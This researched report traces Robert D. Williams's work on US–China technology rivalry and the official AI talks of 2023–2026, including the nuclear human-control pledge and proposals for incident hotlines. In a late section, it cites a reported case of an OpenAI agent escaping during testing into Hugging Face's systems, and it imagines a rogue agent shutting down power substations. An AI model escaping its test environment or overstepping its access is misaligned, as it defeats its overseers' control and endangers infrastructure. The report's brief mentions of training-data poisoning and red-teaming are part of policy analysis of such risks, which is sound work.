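# Robert D. Williams on US–China government talks about AI risk

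## Who is Robert D. Williams, and how does he approach technology rivalry with China?

Robert D. Williams is a lawyer and China scholar who in 2015 became executive director of the Paul Tsai China Center, Yale Law School's center for work on Chinese law and US–China relations. He writes about technology issues that involve both trade and national security, and he has joined unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. His work bears on whether states that compete to build a technology can also talk usefully about its dangers, a question the two governments have faced since their presidents took up AI risk in November 2023. His main papers on technology date from earlier, between 2018 and 2020, and deal mostly with what the United States should do at home and with its allies.

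### Career and posts

Williams earned his law degree at Harvard, clerked at the Justice Department and for a federal appeals judge, and spent a year at a law firm before he moved to Yale in 2012, according to the curriculum vitae that Brookings (2018) published. Brookings, a Washington think tank, made him a nonresident fellow in 2018 and later a nonresident senior fellow. He also became a contributing editor of Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. His early work was on China's legal system. In 2013, ChinaFile ran his commentary on the end of re-education through labor, a punishment that Chinese authorities could impose without a criminal trial.

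It is unclear which posts he holds now. An undated Lawfare biography, *Robert D. Williams*, still lists both his Yale and Brookings titles. But Brookings's list of China experts in January 2026 did not include him, so his Brookings fellowship has probably ended. Yale Law School's *Administration and Faculty* for 2026–27 also omits him. This is weaker evidence that he has left Yale, because the same list omits Jamie Horsley and Susan Thornton, whom Brookings described in January as senior fellows of the Yale center.

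### Official and unofficial talks

In an official dialogue (Track 1), serving officials speak for their states. Because they can commit their governments, they tend to keep to approved positions. Each side then publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the two may differ. In an unofficial dialogue (Track 2), scholars, former officials and industry experts meet. They can't bind anyone, so they are freer to try out ideas. Track 1.5 is a mixed form in which some serving officials join the experts.

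Williams has worked on Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues on subjects that include cybersecurity, technology governance and the South China Sea, according to Coursalytics' *Robert Williams*, a copy of his Brookings biography. The biography does not name AI among the subjects. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened an unofficial dialogue on AI since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon undersecretary, described it at an event held by Brookings (2025). Those meetings helped prepare the official one in Geneva in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

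### The contest over AI, and export controls

Both governments see AI as a source of wealth and military power, and the same program often serves both ends. Software that recognizes faces for a social network can also pick out targets in drone footage. Williams (2018) wrote in *The Innovation-Security Conundrum in U.S.-China Relations* that almost any lead in technology is a potential military lead. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted China to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and it has long tried to lower the barriers between private companies and the defense industry. The dangers of AI also cross borders. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that American models had found software flaws experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon.

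The US government has responded to China's ambitions with a range of restrictions. Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* (2022) lists divestment orders, visa bans, sanctions and tariffs, but export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology abroad, matter most for AI. The Commerce Department keeps lists of sensitive goods and of foreign companies. A seller needs a license to ship a listed item to a restricted country, or to ship American technology to a company on the department's Entity List. The department can refuse to grant one.

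Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment, shows how far such controls can reach. Williams (2020) recounts the steps against the company in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*. In May 2019 the department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List. Huawei then bought fewer American chips and relied on foreign factories, many of which used American machines. A year later the department barred factories anywhere in the world from using American machinery or software to make Huawei's chips. In August 2020 it widened the rule again and listed 38 more Huawei companies. In October 2022 the department broadly restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

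Williams supported controls of this kind in principle but worried about their breadth. The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 directed the Commerce Department to lead a search for "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. That November, in Lawfare's *In the Balance*, he warned that controls on AI as a whole could backfire. After the Second World War, the US government could regulate aerospace with some confidence because it was the industry's largest customer and paid for most of the research. AI companies, however, depend on commercial markets, and most of the leading researchers work outside government. A company that faced a heavy licensing process for sales to China might cut its research or move it elsewhere, and Chinese competitors without that burden would gain. He wanted controls that targeted specific technologies, were proportionate to the risk,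 and involved allies.

### What "Beyond Huawei and TikTok" separates

Williams wrote the 2020 paper for a University of Pennsylvania project while the Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok. In it he examines the securitization of technology policy, which means treating a commercial or technical matter as a question of national security. His main example is personal data. Chinese hackers had taken security-clearance records and other sensitive information on 22 million Americans from a federal agency, and financial data on 147 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax. American officials came to see such data as raw material for AI and espionage. Williams argues that they now equated data security with national security, a shift that arguably brought the United States closer to views long held in Beijing.

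He does not dismiss the fear. His complaint is that "national security" had become a single label for several different worries, and he sorts them into two groups. One group comes from the technology itself. 5G networks and AI have civilian and military uses, and so many other products depend on them that economic and security interests are hard to separate; he calls this the "omni-use problem." The other group comes from China's system of government, where he finds four grounds for distrust:

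- Chinese leaders have declared their ambition to lead the world in science and technology, and some of their plans imply a smaller market share for foreign companies.
- Economic practice includes the theft of trade secrets, subsidies, and rules that push foreign companies to hand over technology.
- The party-state has such power over companies that a Chinese firm cannot prove its independence, even if it wants to be independent.
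- Human rights are at stake, above all in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Chinese companies may carry surveillance and censorship abroad.

Williams writes that joint ventures and investment in foreign start-ups are mostly ordinary competition, and he cites the scholar Meg Rithmire to counter the belief that every move by a Chinese firm follows a plan made in Beijing. But he finds it inconceivable that a Chinese company could meaningfully resist a government request for data in a national security matter.

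Huawei is the easier of his two cases because a telecom network is infrastructure. Older networks sent traffic through central hardware, where an operator could inspect it. 5G uses software to route traffic through scattered devices, which removes those checkpoints and gives attackers more ways in, whoever makes the equipment. British auditors reported in 2019 that Huawei's software practices raised the risk to British operators, and any hacker, Chinese or not, could exploit such faults. Williams adds that few if any of Huawei's competitors had faced the same scrutiny. The political danger is that Huawei would have to help the Chinese government with spying or sabotage if asked, which an audit of the code cannot resolve. Other complaints concern Huawei's business, including state support that the *Wall Street Journal* put at as much as $75 billion and American charges that the company stole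 trade secrets.

### The AI example: ByteDance and TikTok

The paper came out in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and does not discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of a given time. Williams sets "artificial general intelligence" aside and describes AI as a family of enabling technologies, akin to electricity, that includes image and speech recognition, prediction, and software that finds flaws in other software. He also discusses weaknesses in AI systems themselves. For example, an attacker can plant training data that teaches a system to make mistakes, or exploit flaws in an autonomous system's goals. He writes that these weaknesses are national security risks where AI helps with military targeting or command, but he treats them as American vulnerabilities and does not propose that the two governments work on them together.

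His example is ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Its apps use data on the behavior of a growing audience to learn what to show users next.

Williams starts with the data TikTok collects on its users. President Trump's order of August 6, 2020 alleged that TikTok could let the Chinese Communist Party track federal employees, collect material for blackmail and spy on companies. A second order, eight days later, gave ByteDance 90 days to sell. There was some precedent. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency group that reviews foreign investments for security risks, had blocked a Chinese purchase of the payments company MoneyGram in 2018 and later made Grindr's Chinese owner agree to sell the dating app. Williams calls the concern about Chinese access to Americans' data legitimate. Yet experts doubted that TikTok's data had much intelligence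 value, and many non-Chinese apps collected similar information. He leaves open whether a general worry about access justifies shutting one company out of the market.

*The Guardian* had reported on guidelines in which ByteDance told moderators to censor videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. Williams finds a security argument against this censorship, separate from the objection that it limits free speech. A company that censors for Beijing shows that it may take direction from Beijing, so it might also hand over data. This is an inference, and he notes that the extent of TikTok's censorship was in dispute.

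Propaganda is harder to deal with. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, American officials feared that a foreign government could shape what Americans see. Williams asks when influence becomes interference, and whether an open society should respond by closing a channel of communication. A ban raises First Amendment problems, which a federal judge in California had just cited in temporarily blocking similar restrictions on the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

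Finally, Williams considers ByteDance's conduct inside China, which Trump's order had left out. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute alleged that the company worked with police bureaus, including those in Xinjiang, and helped spread official propaganda about the region. The Commerce Department had already put several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List for their part in surveillance there. ByteDance made no surveillance hardware and was not under export controls. Williams says details were scarce and calls for more research.

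Williams gives no verdict on the company, but he separates data collection, censorship and propaganda, which the order had presented as one threat. Each then needs its own evidence, and a forced sale is not obviously the remedy for all three.

### What he recommends

Williams thought American policy had focused on a few Chinese companies and neglected rules for all companies. Companies without Chinese owners can also lose data, as Equifax did. He wants Congress to pass a federal privacy law that covers every company in the US market, whatever its nationality, and that both regulators and private citizens can enforce. He would also make companies liable for damage caused by known software flaws they leave unpatched.

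Williams proposes a digital trade agreement among countries with strong data protection, which might in time give China a reason to improve its own rules. He favors disrupting hacking operations and imposing joint sanctions with allies, because American indictments had not noticeably deterred the hackers, and he says clear signals are necessary to avoid escalation. He also wants a coordinating group across federal agencies, similar to CFIUS, to study the likely side effects of export controls, visa rules and company listings.

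The privacy law does not fully fit Williams's own analysis. It would limit what TikTok could collect and therefore hand over, but it would not enable ByteDance to refuse a demand from Beijing. Williams would reserve CFIUS for risks that general rules miss, but he does not settle how often it would have to intervene or whether TikTok would be such a case.

Williams hopes that high standards, shared among democracies, will push Chinese companies and eventually their government toward better conduct, though he concedes that this is "perhaps even a long shot." None of the recommendations is for talks with China about AI.

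### Agreements with a rival government

Williams's work on hacking is his closest work on bargains with Beijing. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. Williams (2018) recalls in *Cyberspace Norms and U.S.-China Relations* that the agreement took years of private diplomacy and public signaling. In *The ‘China, Inc.+’ Challenge to Cyberspace Norms*, published in February 2018, he asked what the two leaders thought they had promised, including what counts as "intent" or "competitive advantage." According to the abstract from the essay's publisher, the Hoover Institution, such norms are hard to build with China because the party-state is deeply involved in the economy and Chinese law takes a very broad view of national security. By 2020 Williams had concluded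 that China had either blatantly violated the pledge or exploited its ambiguities. This is stronger evidence against vague promises that are hard to verify than against talking at all.

Williams also criticized American conduct. In July 2018, he asked why China's leaders would not conclude, as US officials had begun to, that AI was vital to security, and give their own industry more state support. Xi may have drawn that lesson from the American threat to cut off chips to ZTE, another Chinese telecom company. Williams wrote that how American officials explained new controls to their Chinese counterparts would therefore "matter greatly," and that tighter rules need not preclude cooperation. He was writing about investment and exports, not the safety of AI systems.

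He came closer to proposing structured talks in December 2021, though again on another subject. In a commentary on the risk of a US–China war, listed on Project Syndicate's *Robert Williams* page, he and Moritz Rudolf imagined a European-led de-escalation effort modeled on the Helsinki Process of the 1970s, in which the Western and Soviet blocs negotiated principles for security and cooperation during the Cold War.

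## What did the two governments agree on AI in 2023 and 2024, and what did Williams say about it?

Between November 2023 and November 2024, the American and Chinese governments agreed to open official talks on AI, held a first round in Geneva, and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No public comment by Williams on these events has surfaced. The closest is his 2021 commentary on de-escalation, whose Project Syndicate summary does not mention AI. His own words therefore don't show why he would want the two governments to discuss AI, which risks he would put first, or what he would expect from the talks.

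### California, November 2023

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, during a week of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings. Both presidents saw a chance to keep competition from turning into a more serious confrontation, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and Xi also hoped to improve his standing at home after a disappointing economic recovery.

Earlier that month, both governments had taken part in the AI Safety Summit in Britain, where the Bletchley Declaration recognized the promise and risks of frontier AI. Before that summit, scientists from the United States, China and other countries had written a joint paper on the risks of advanced systems, as The Diplomat (2024) recounts.

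Press reports had raised hopes of something more specific. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, they indicated that Washington wanted to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which a state orders or prevents the use of nuclear weapons), or at least to hold a formal dialogue on the subject. The *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, predicted a pledge that would also cover autonomous weapons such as drones.

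No such pledge came, but Biden announced three points of agreement: renewed contact between the armed forces, cooperation against narcotics, and talks on AI. The first two got most of the attention. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) noted that details of the AI talks were scant, though experts still thought a later agreement might cover nuclear systems.

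The two governments described the AI talks differently. The White House readout said the talks were meant to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. Xinhua, China's official news agency, listed "establishing a dialogue between governments on artificial intelligence" among the areas where the leaders had agreed to cooperate more. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary by Graham Webster and Ryan Hass, compares the two versions and calls the Chinese one more circumspect.

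In the American version, the purpose of the talks was to reduce risk. In the Chinese version, the two governments had agreed only to a dialogue about AI, so Chinese officials could raise almost any AI topic, including American limits on chip sales, without departing from what Xinhua had reported.

Webster and Hass saw a related problem in the term "AI", which in US–China meetings could mean anything from self-driving cars and face recognition to ChatGPT. They wanted officials to pick a few topics where progress was possible. On military AI, they suggested shared expectations about how rigorously to test systems before using them in the field, and an early understanding that only humans may decide on a nuclear launch. They also proposed working on safe data sharing, for example for disease research, and on compatible ways to label AI-generated content. They advised China not to complain about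 US chip controls, because the Biden administration would not negotiate over them, and the United States not to condemn surveillance inside China, because that would stall the talks.

At home, Biden presented the talks as part of managing a continuing rivalry. He told reporters that the United States would "compete vigorously" but responsibly with China, and would work with it where their interests coincided. The Washington Times (2023) reported the next day that critics said the Chinese government could not be trusted on AI rules, and that American allies wanted a say in any cooperation.

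### Geneva, May 2024

Months of preparation followed. In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, and afterward the first round of talks appeared set for the spring. On the eve of that round, Capelouto (2024) reported in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* that neither experts nor officials expected pledges of cooperation.

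In 2022 the United States pledged always to keep a human "in the loop" for the use of nuclear weapons, meaning that a person must take part in the decision. Early in May 2024 a State Department official urged China to match that commitment, according to RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS considered the matter urgent because China's arsenal was growing fast, from an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 to 410 in 2023 and about 500 in January 2024. The American stockpile was still far larger, at 3,708. China's military had not made the commitment, though Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI, in an Associated Press report by Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*.

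The officials met on May 14. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. His American counterparts were Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. These names come from the Chinese readout, which the website Geopolitechs translated.

China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. In a separate commentary, Geopolitechs inferred from this delegation that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to manage relations with the United States, much like talks on climate change, with AI safety second. The choice of Yang as chair supports that reading. Including the internet regulator and the industry ministry counts somewhat against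 it, because both are directly responsible for domestic technology. A clearer limitation is that Geopolitechs lists no Chinese military body in the delegation, although the most specific American request concerned nuclear weapons.

Each government published its own account afterward. The American spokeswoman said the United States had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (China), but she did not say what kind of misuse. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* links this complaint to Beijing's earlier protests against the export controls on advanced chips. In August 2023 Biden had also signed an order to restrict American investment in China's AI industry.

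The governments also disagreed about the proper forum. China wanted the United Nations to take a leading role in governing AI worldwide, which could have reduced American influence over the rules.

So one of the two grievances that Webster and Hass had wanted to keep out of the talks came up in the first session. It is unclear whether the other did, because "misuse" could mean surveillance but could equally mean hacking or disinformation.

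The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no decisions, though both expressed satisfaction at having met, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Chinese state media gave a warmer account. The headline of Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) praised the talks, but the article also cited experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation.

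### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met again on November 16, 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, two months before Biden left office. They talked for about 90 minutes, and the main result on AI was one sentence, which affirmed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." A more general sentence about weighing the risks of military AI also appeared in the White House statement, which SENSI's *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide* reprints in part.

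This time the two governments agreed on common wording. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls it the presidents' first substantive joint statement on the dangers of AI to national security. The United States had already made its own pledge in 2022, and the Biden administration had addressed the point again in a national security memorandum in October 2024. But China had never said this before, as NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported from Lima.

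### Why China had not said it before

Sullivan writes that even a promise to keep machines from starting a nuclear war took more than a year to negotiate, because Beijing was skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk and Russia opposed such language. As Biden's national security adviser, he took part in the diplomacy and knew it firsthand, but he also has some interest in showing that the result was hard to get.

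Other evidence supports Williams's account of Chinese reluctance. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that Beijing had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months before Lima. Chris McGuire, who led work on US–China AI policy at the National Security Council, also points to China's distrust of arms control. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues for a narrow dialogue backed by pressure. Even an obvious statement about nuclear forces sets a precedent for a government that avoids discussing them. However, all of these explanations come from outside the Chinese government, and Beijing may have had other reasons.

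R. David Edelman, a Brookings scholar, puts more weight on unofficial dialogue. In Brookings' 2025 collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, he writes that around 2020 serious defense officials in both capitals suspected the other side of placing AI on or near the nuclear "button," even though the AI systems of the time were known to be unreliable. Each side was therefore tempted to plan for a threat that might not exist.

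In Edelman's account, experts outside government kept talking when formal contact had stopped, and did so under both Republican and Democratic administrations. They explained what the technology could do and how each side used it. The governments could then work out what they were willing to promise, and quiet diplomacy turned this into the sentence they agreed on in Lima.

Edelman's and Sullivan's accounts are compatible, since unofficial talks could have prepared the two sides for the year of official negotiations that followed. Edelman would use the same method for other new technologies, such as quantum computing and synthetic biology. Williams has taken part in unofficial dialogues on related subjects, but there is no evidence that he joined the ones Edelman describes.

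### What the sentence covers

The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in a longer process. Before a leader decides, satellites and radars monitor for signs of an attack, analysts interpret the data, and staff prepare targets and options. If the leader gives an order, a communications system has to carry it to the forces. The two presidents affirmed human control over the decision but did not rule out using AI in the steps that lead up to it.

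Those steps can shape the decision. Suppose a warning system that uses AI mistakes harmless objects for incoming missiles. A president with only minutes to respond would see a high-confidence warning, perhaps with a recommended target list, and could do little to check either. If he ordered a strike, a human would have made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires, but based on a machine's error.

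Much of the later discussion is about this gap. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), published three weeks after the Lima meeting, examines the risks of AI in nuclear command and control that remain when a human is in the loop. John Shanahan, a retired American general, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a launch. But he thinks the wider question is more complicated than people usually assume, as the subtitle of his *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) indicates. AI could make parts of the system more efficient, which gives both militaries a reason to keep using it there.

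The agreement does not mention nuclear early warning, planning or communications, but some descriptions make it sound broader than it is. Patricia Kim, another contributor to the 2025 Brookings collection, writes that the two governments pledged to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems, which would cover all three.

Kim also says that implementation and verification will matter far more than rhetoric. The presidents announced no means of verification, and one would be hard to devise. Inspectors would need access to some of each country's most secret systems, and an operator could change the software after an inspection. In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Mennesson and Harjani (October 2025) found that both countries were still opaque about the role of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Mennesson and Harjani blame competition, which leads each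 government to put strategic advantage ahead of stability.

The wording of the Lima sentence is open to dispute even where it applies. If software recommends a strike and an officer has one minute to approve it, the two governments might disagree about whether a human controls the decision. In 2018, Williams asked what Obama and Xi thought they were promising when they agreed to limit commercial hacking. The same question applies to the Lima sentence, though he is not known to have asked it.

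The statement could still be useful without verification if it eased the suspicions Edelman describes. A government that believes its rival has automated its launch decisions may feel pressure to speed up its own decisions. A public denial by national leaders gives officials on both sides a common position to cite in later talks, though it cannot prove that belief wrong. Edelman also sees the statement as a small sign that China's aversion to discussing its nuclear posture had weakened.

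Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest overall and the Lima statement as the most significant of them. The statement did not address most of what the White House had called "the risks of advanced AI systems" a year earlier, such as accidents with frontier models or their use by criminals. The presidents also did not announce an incident channel, an agreed way for the two governments to contact each other quickly about a dangerous AI event. That idea had become part of the formal talks by November 2026, when Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue* discussed it.

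## How well does the case for talking stand up to its critics and to the talks of 2026?

Much of the argument about official AI talks dates from 2026. In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume the talks after a two-year gap. Few critics oppose talking altogether. They worry about what Beijing would ask for, whether anyone could verify a promise, and whether Washington can seek cooperation while it tightens restrictions. The replies come mainly from former officials and from scholars at Brookings, Carnegie and Tsinghua. Williams contributes indirectly, through his earlier writing on export controls and hacking.

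### Export controls and the failure at Geneva

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He puts China eight months behind the United States in AI and says its leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models. As evidence, he cites the May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where he says American technical experts outlined the greatest shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls.

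Other American assessments of the Geneva meeting are also negative, but they differ on the cause. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two sides expected different conversations. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched. In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with R. David Edelman, Ryan Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames diplomats for failing to align the two agendas beforehand.

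A better-prepared meeting could succeed if poor preparation sank this one, but preparation would not help much if Beijing only wanted chips. The record fits both explanations. McGuire describes the Chinese team as diplomats, leaving out the technology agencies that also took part, though Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes these as supporting agencies. It adds that the Americans saw the dialogue as a specialized channel for managing risk, while China cared more about the wider relationship. A Chinese official with that priority would have had good reason to raise Beijing's main grievance about technology.

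McGuire would limit any talks to safety and tighten export controls at the same time. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, or smuggle them in through third countries. He estimates that closing these loopholes could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and would comply with them because it feared being caught. His precedent is the Cuban Missile Crisis. Years of talks had produced nothing, but nine months after the crisis Washington and Moscow had signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China has never had such a scare, and McGuire does not want to wait for one.

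The plan assumes that the leading country would still accept limits on itself. But in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A longer lead could make him more reluctant. Pressure may also not work as McGuire expects. Asia Times found a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

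Singer agrees with McGuire that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety promises, but he argues that Chinese attitudes have changed since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. That makes it harder to dismiss the risks as an American pretext. Singer would begin by sharing methods for testing models, such as "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave so its developer can fix the fault. He would withhold some things, including the prompts testers use to extract sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models.

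Former American officials offer a more self-interested reply. They think talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This benefit does not depend on Beijing's good faith, but Chinese officials could learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

The renewed talks have shown little sign so far of loosening the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

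### Promises that are hard to verify

R Street, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, welcomes talks but opposes any formal agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites two treaties that failed. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships, but Japan left the system in 1934 and built as it liked, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programs in history.

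R Street expects AI to be at least as hard to police because it has no equivalent of tonnage. A model's parameter count, the number of values it learns in training, is a poor guide to what it can do. A research program that follows the rules also looks much like one that breaks them.

The germ weapons treaty is a closer parallel to an AI agreement than the naval treaty is, because a banned AI project could stay hidden inside a permitted one, much as the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons program behind a treaty. Battleships are hard to hide and Japan left openly, so the naval treaty mainly shows that a partner can quit. McGuire also considers an agreement on AI safety impossible to verify, and Williams's verdict on the 2015 hacking pledge lends that view some support.

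The best reply to critics of the talks is to propose more modest steps. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes nonbinding guidelines for frontier models, a limited exchange of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. Common guidelines would make it harder for criminals to pick whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. None of these steps limits a model's abilities, so a country that followed them would not have to give up its lead. R Street itself accepts voluntary norms and crisis channels, and it cites the Washington–Moscow hotline as a success.

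Even a modest promise to report AI accidents can be lopsided, because a government that reports one reveals a weakness in its own companies' systems. If the other government never reports anything, the exchange will probably die out. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, tries to prevent this by proposing that the two governments agree on which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens if one fails to do so. Such rules would strengthen the channel, but they would also move it toward the binding commitments that R Street opposes. And a penalty could apply only to unreported accidents that came to light some other way.

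### Cooperation alongside restrictions

Chinese scholars have the opposite complaint. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who works with Edelman in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, wants official talks. But in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) she writes that Washington asks to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Her main example is what happened after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Debate grew in Washington over whether Chinese companies had used American models' answers to train their own, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

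Xiao also criticizes Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which left Washington to set most of the topics. She sees restrictions on both sides. For example, after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba banned its employees from using it.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocity, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She would exchange incident reports and testing methods, but she says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States alone had written. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to treat open-source models or scientific exchange as security matters. Her warning resembles Williams's 2020 complaint about the "national security" label.

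Americans reply that a government can compete and still share a warning. Bessent said keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition." McGuire points to the Cold War, when the two superpowers negotiated but never helped each other build nuclear weapons. In 2018, Williams took a similar view of investment and export rules.

These replies show that the two policies are logically compatible. Xiao has a more practical worry, that new restrictions can sour a meeting or stop it from happening, so she suggests avoiding new sanctions or technology controls just before a dialogue. In November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent. Xi still met him, but presidents have many other reasons to meet, so this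 is weak evidence of how a technical working group would fare.

### The military maritime talks

The American and Chinese militaries already have some experience of talking about accidents without trusting each other. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in 1998, their officers meet to discuss the safety of ships and aircraft operating near one another. Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren use these talks as a model in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both governments see some practical or strategic value in them.

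Godek and Elmgren propose a standing AI dialogue in which officials would agree on what counts as an AI incident, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterward. Industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would join its subgroups.

The precedent also has a weakness, because the maritime talks stopped when tension was high and officers had most reason to talk. China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The agreement survived, but the talks resumed only in 2024. AI adds another difficulty, because private companies run most frontier models, whereas a navy commands its own ships. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" between the people who understand the systems, who mostly work outside government, and the officials who must manage a crisis.

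Edelman says the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI has lasted seven years despite a lack of mutual trust because both countries fear that AI could lead them into an unintended war or help terrorists build biological weapons. Hass says progress has been uneven and some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. The dialogue is good evidence that experts can keep talking, but weaker evidence that governments can. Edelman himself says one benefit of unofficial talks is that governments can deny any connection with the results.

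Mutual interest also depends on what each government sees as the danger. Both can oppose a terrorist group that uses AI. But Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers use them in cyberattacks, and he says the best defense is for American labs to stay ahead. If officials on each side mainly fear the other country's AI, they have less to work on together, though they may have a greater need for a way to prevent misunderstandings.

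### A hypothetical attack

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into the control systems of several American power companies and starts shutting down substations. Investigators find that it runs on a Chinese model that anyone can download and that its commands come from rented servers in Shenzhen. The Chinese government, criminals, or a third country that wants to frame China could be behind the attack, or a Chinese company could have lost control of the agent during a test.

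The last possibility is plausible. Xiao cites a reported incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

With an incident channel, American officials could send the server addresses to a designated Chinese office within minutes. That office could find out who rented the machines, order the hosting company to disconnect them, and say whether Chinese utilities were also under attack. It could also pass on a company's admission that a test had gone wrong. Chan thinks such a channel would help clarify who was responsible and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Even an incomplete answer might persuade an American president to wait before retaliating.

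The channel could not prove that a denial was true. A guilty government would say it was innocent, and an innocent one might not yet know what a company in its own country had done. If the servers went offline ten minutes after the call, that could mean an innocent government had acted quickly or a guilty one was trying to hide its involvement. American officials might withhold their best evidence to protect how they got it, and Chinese officials would then have little reason to accept the accusation.

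A hotline also works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline for AI incidents could fail the same way unless the staff on both ends knew each other and had orders to respond.

### The record of 2026

After the Beijing summit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an official AI dialogue but gave no details of its scope. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also said talks could begin in four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. On September 4, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term solely about AI.

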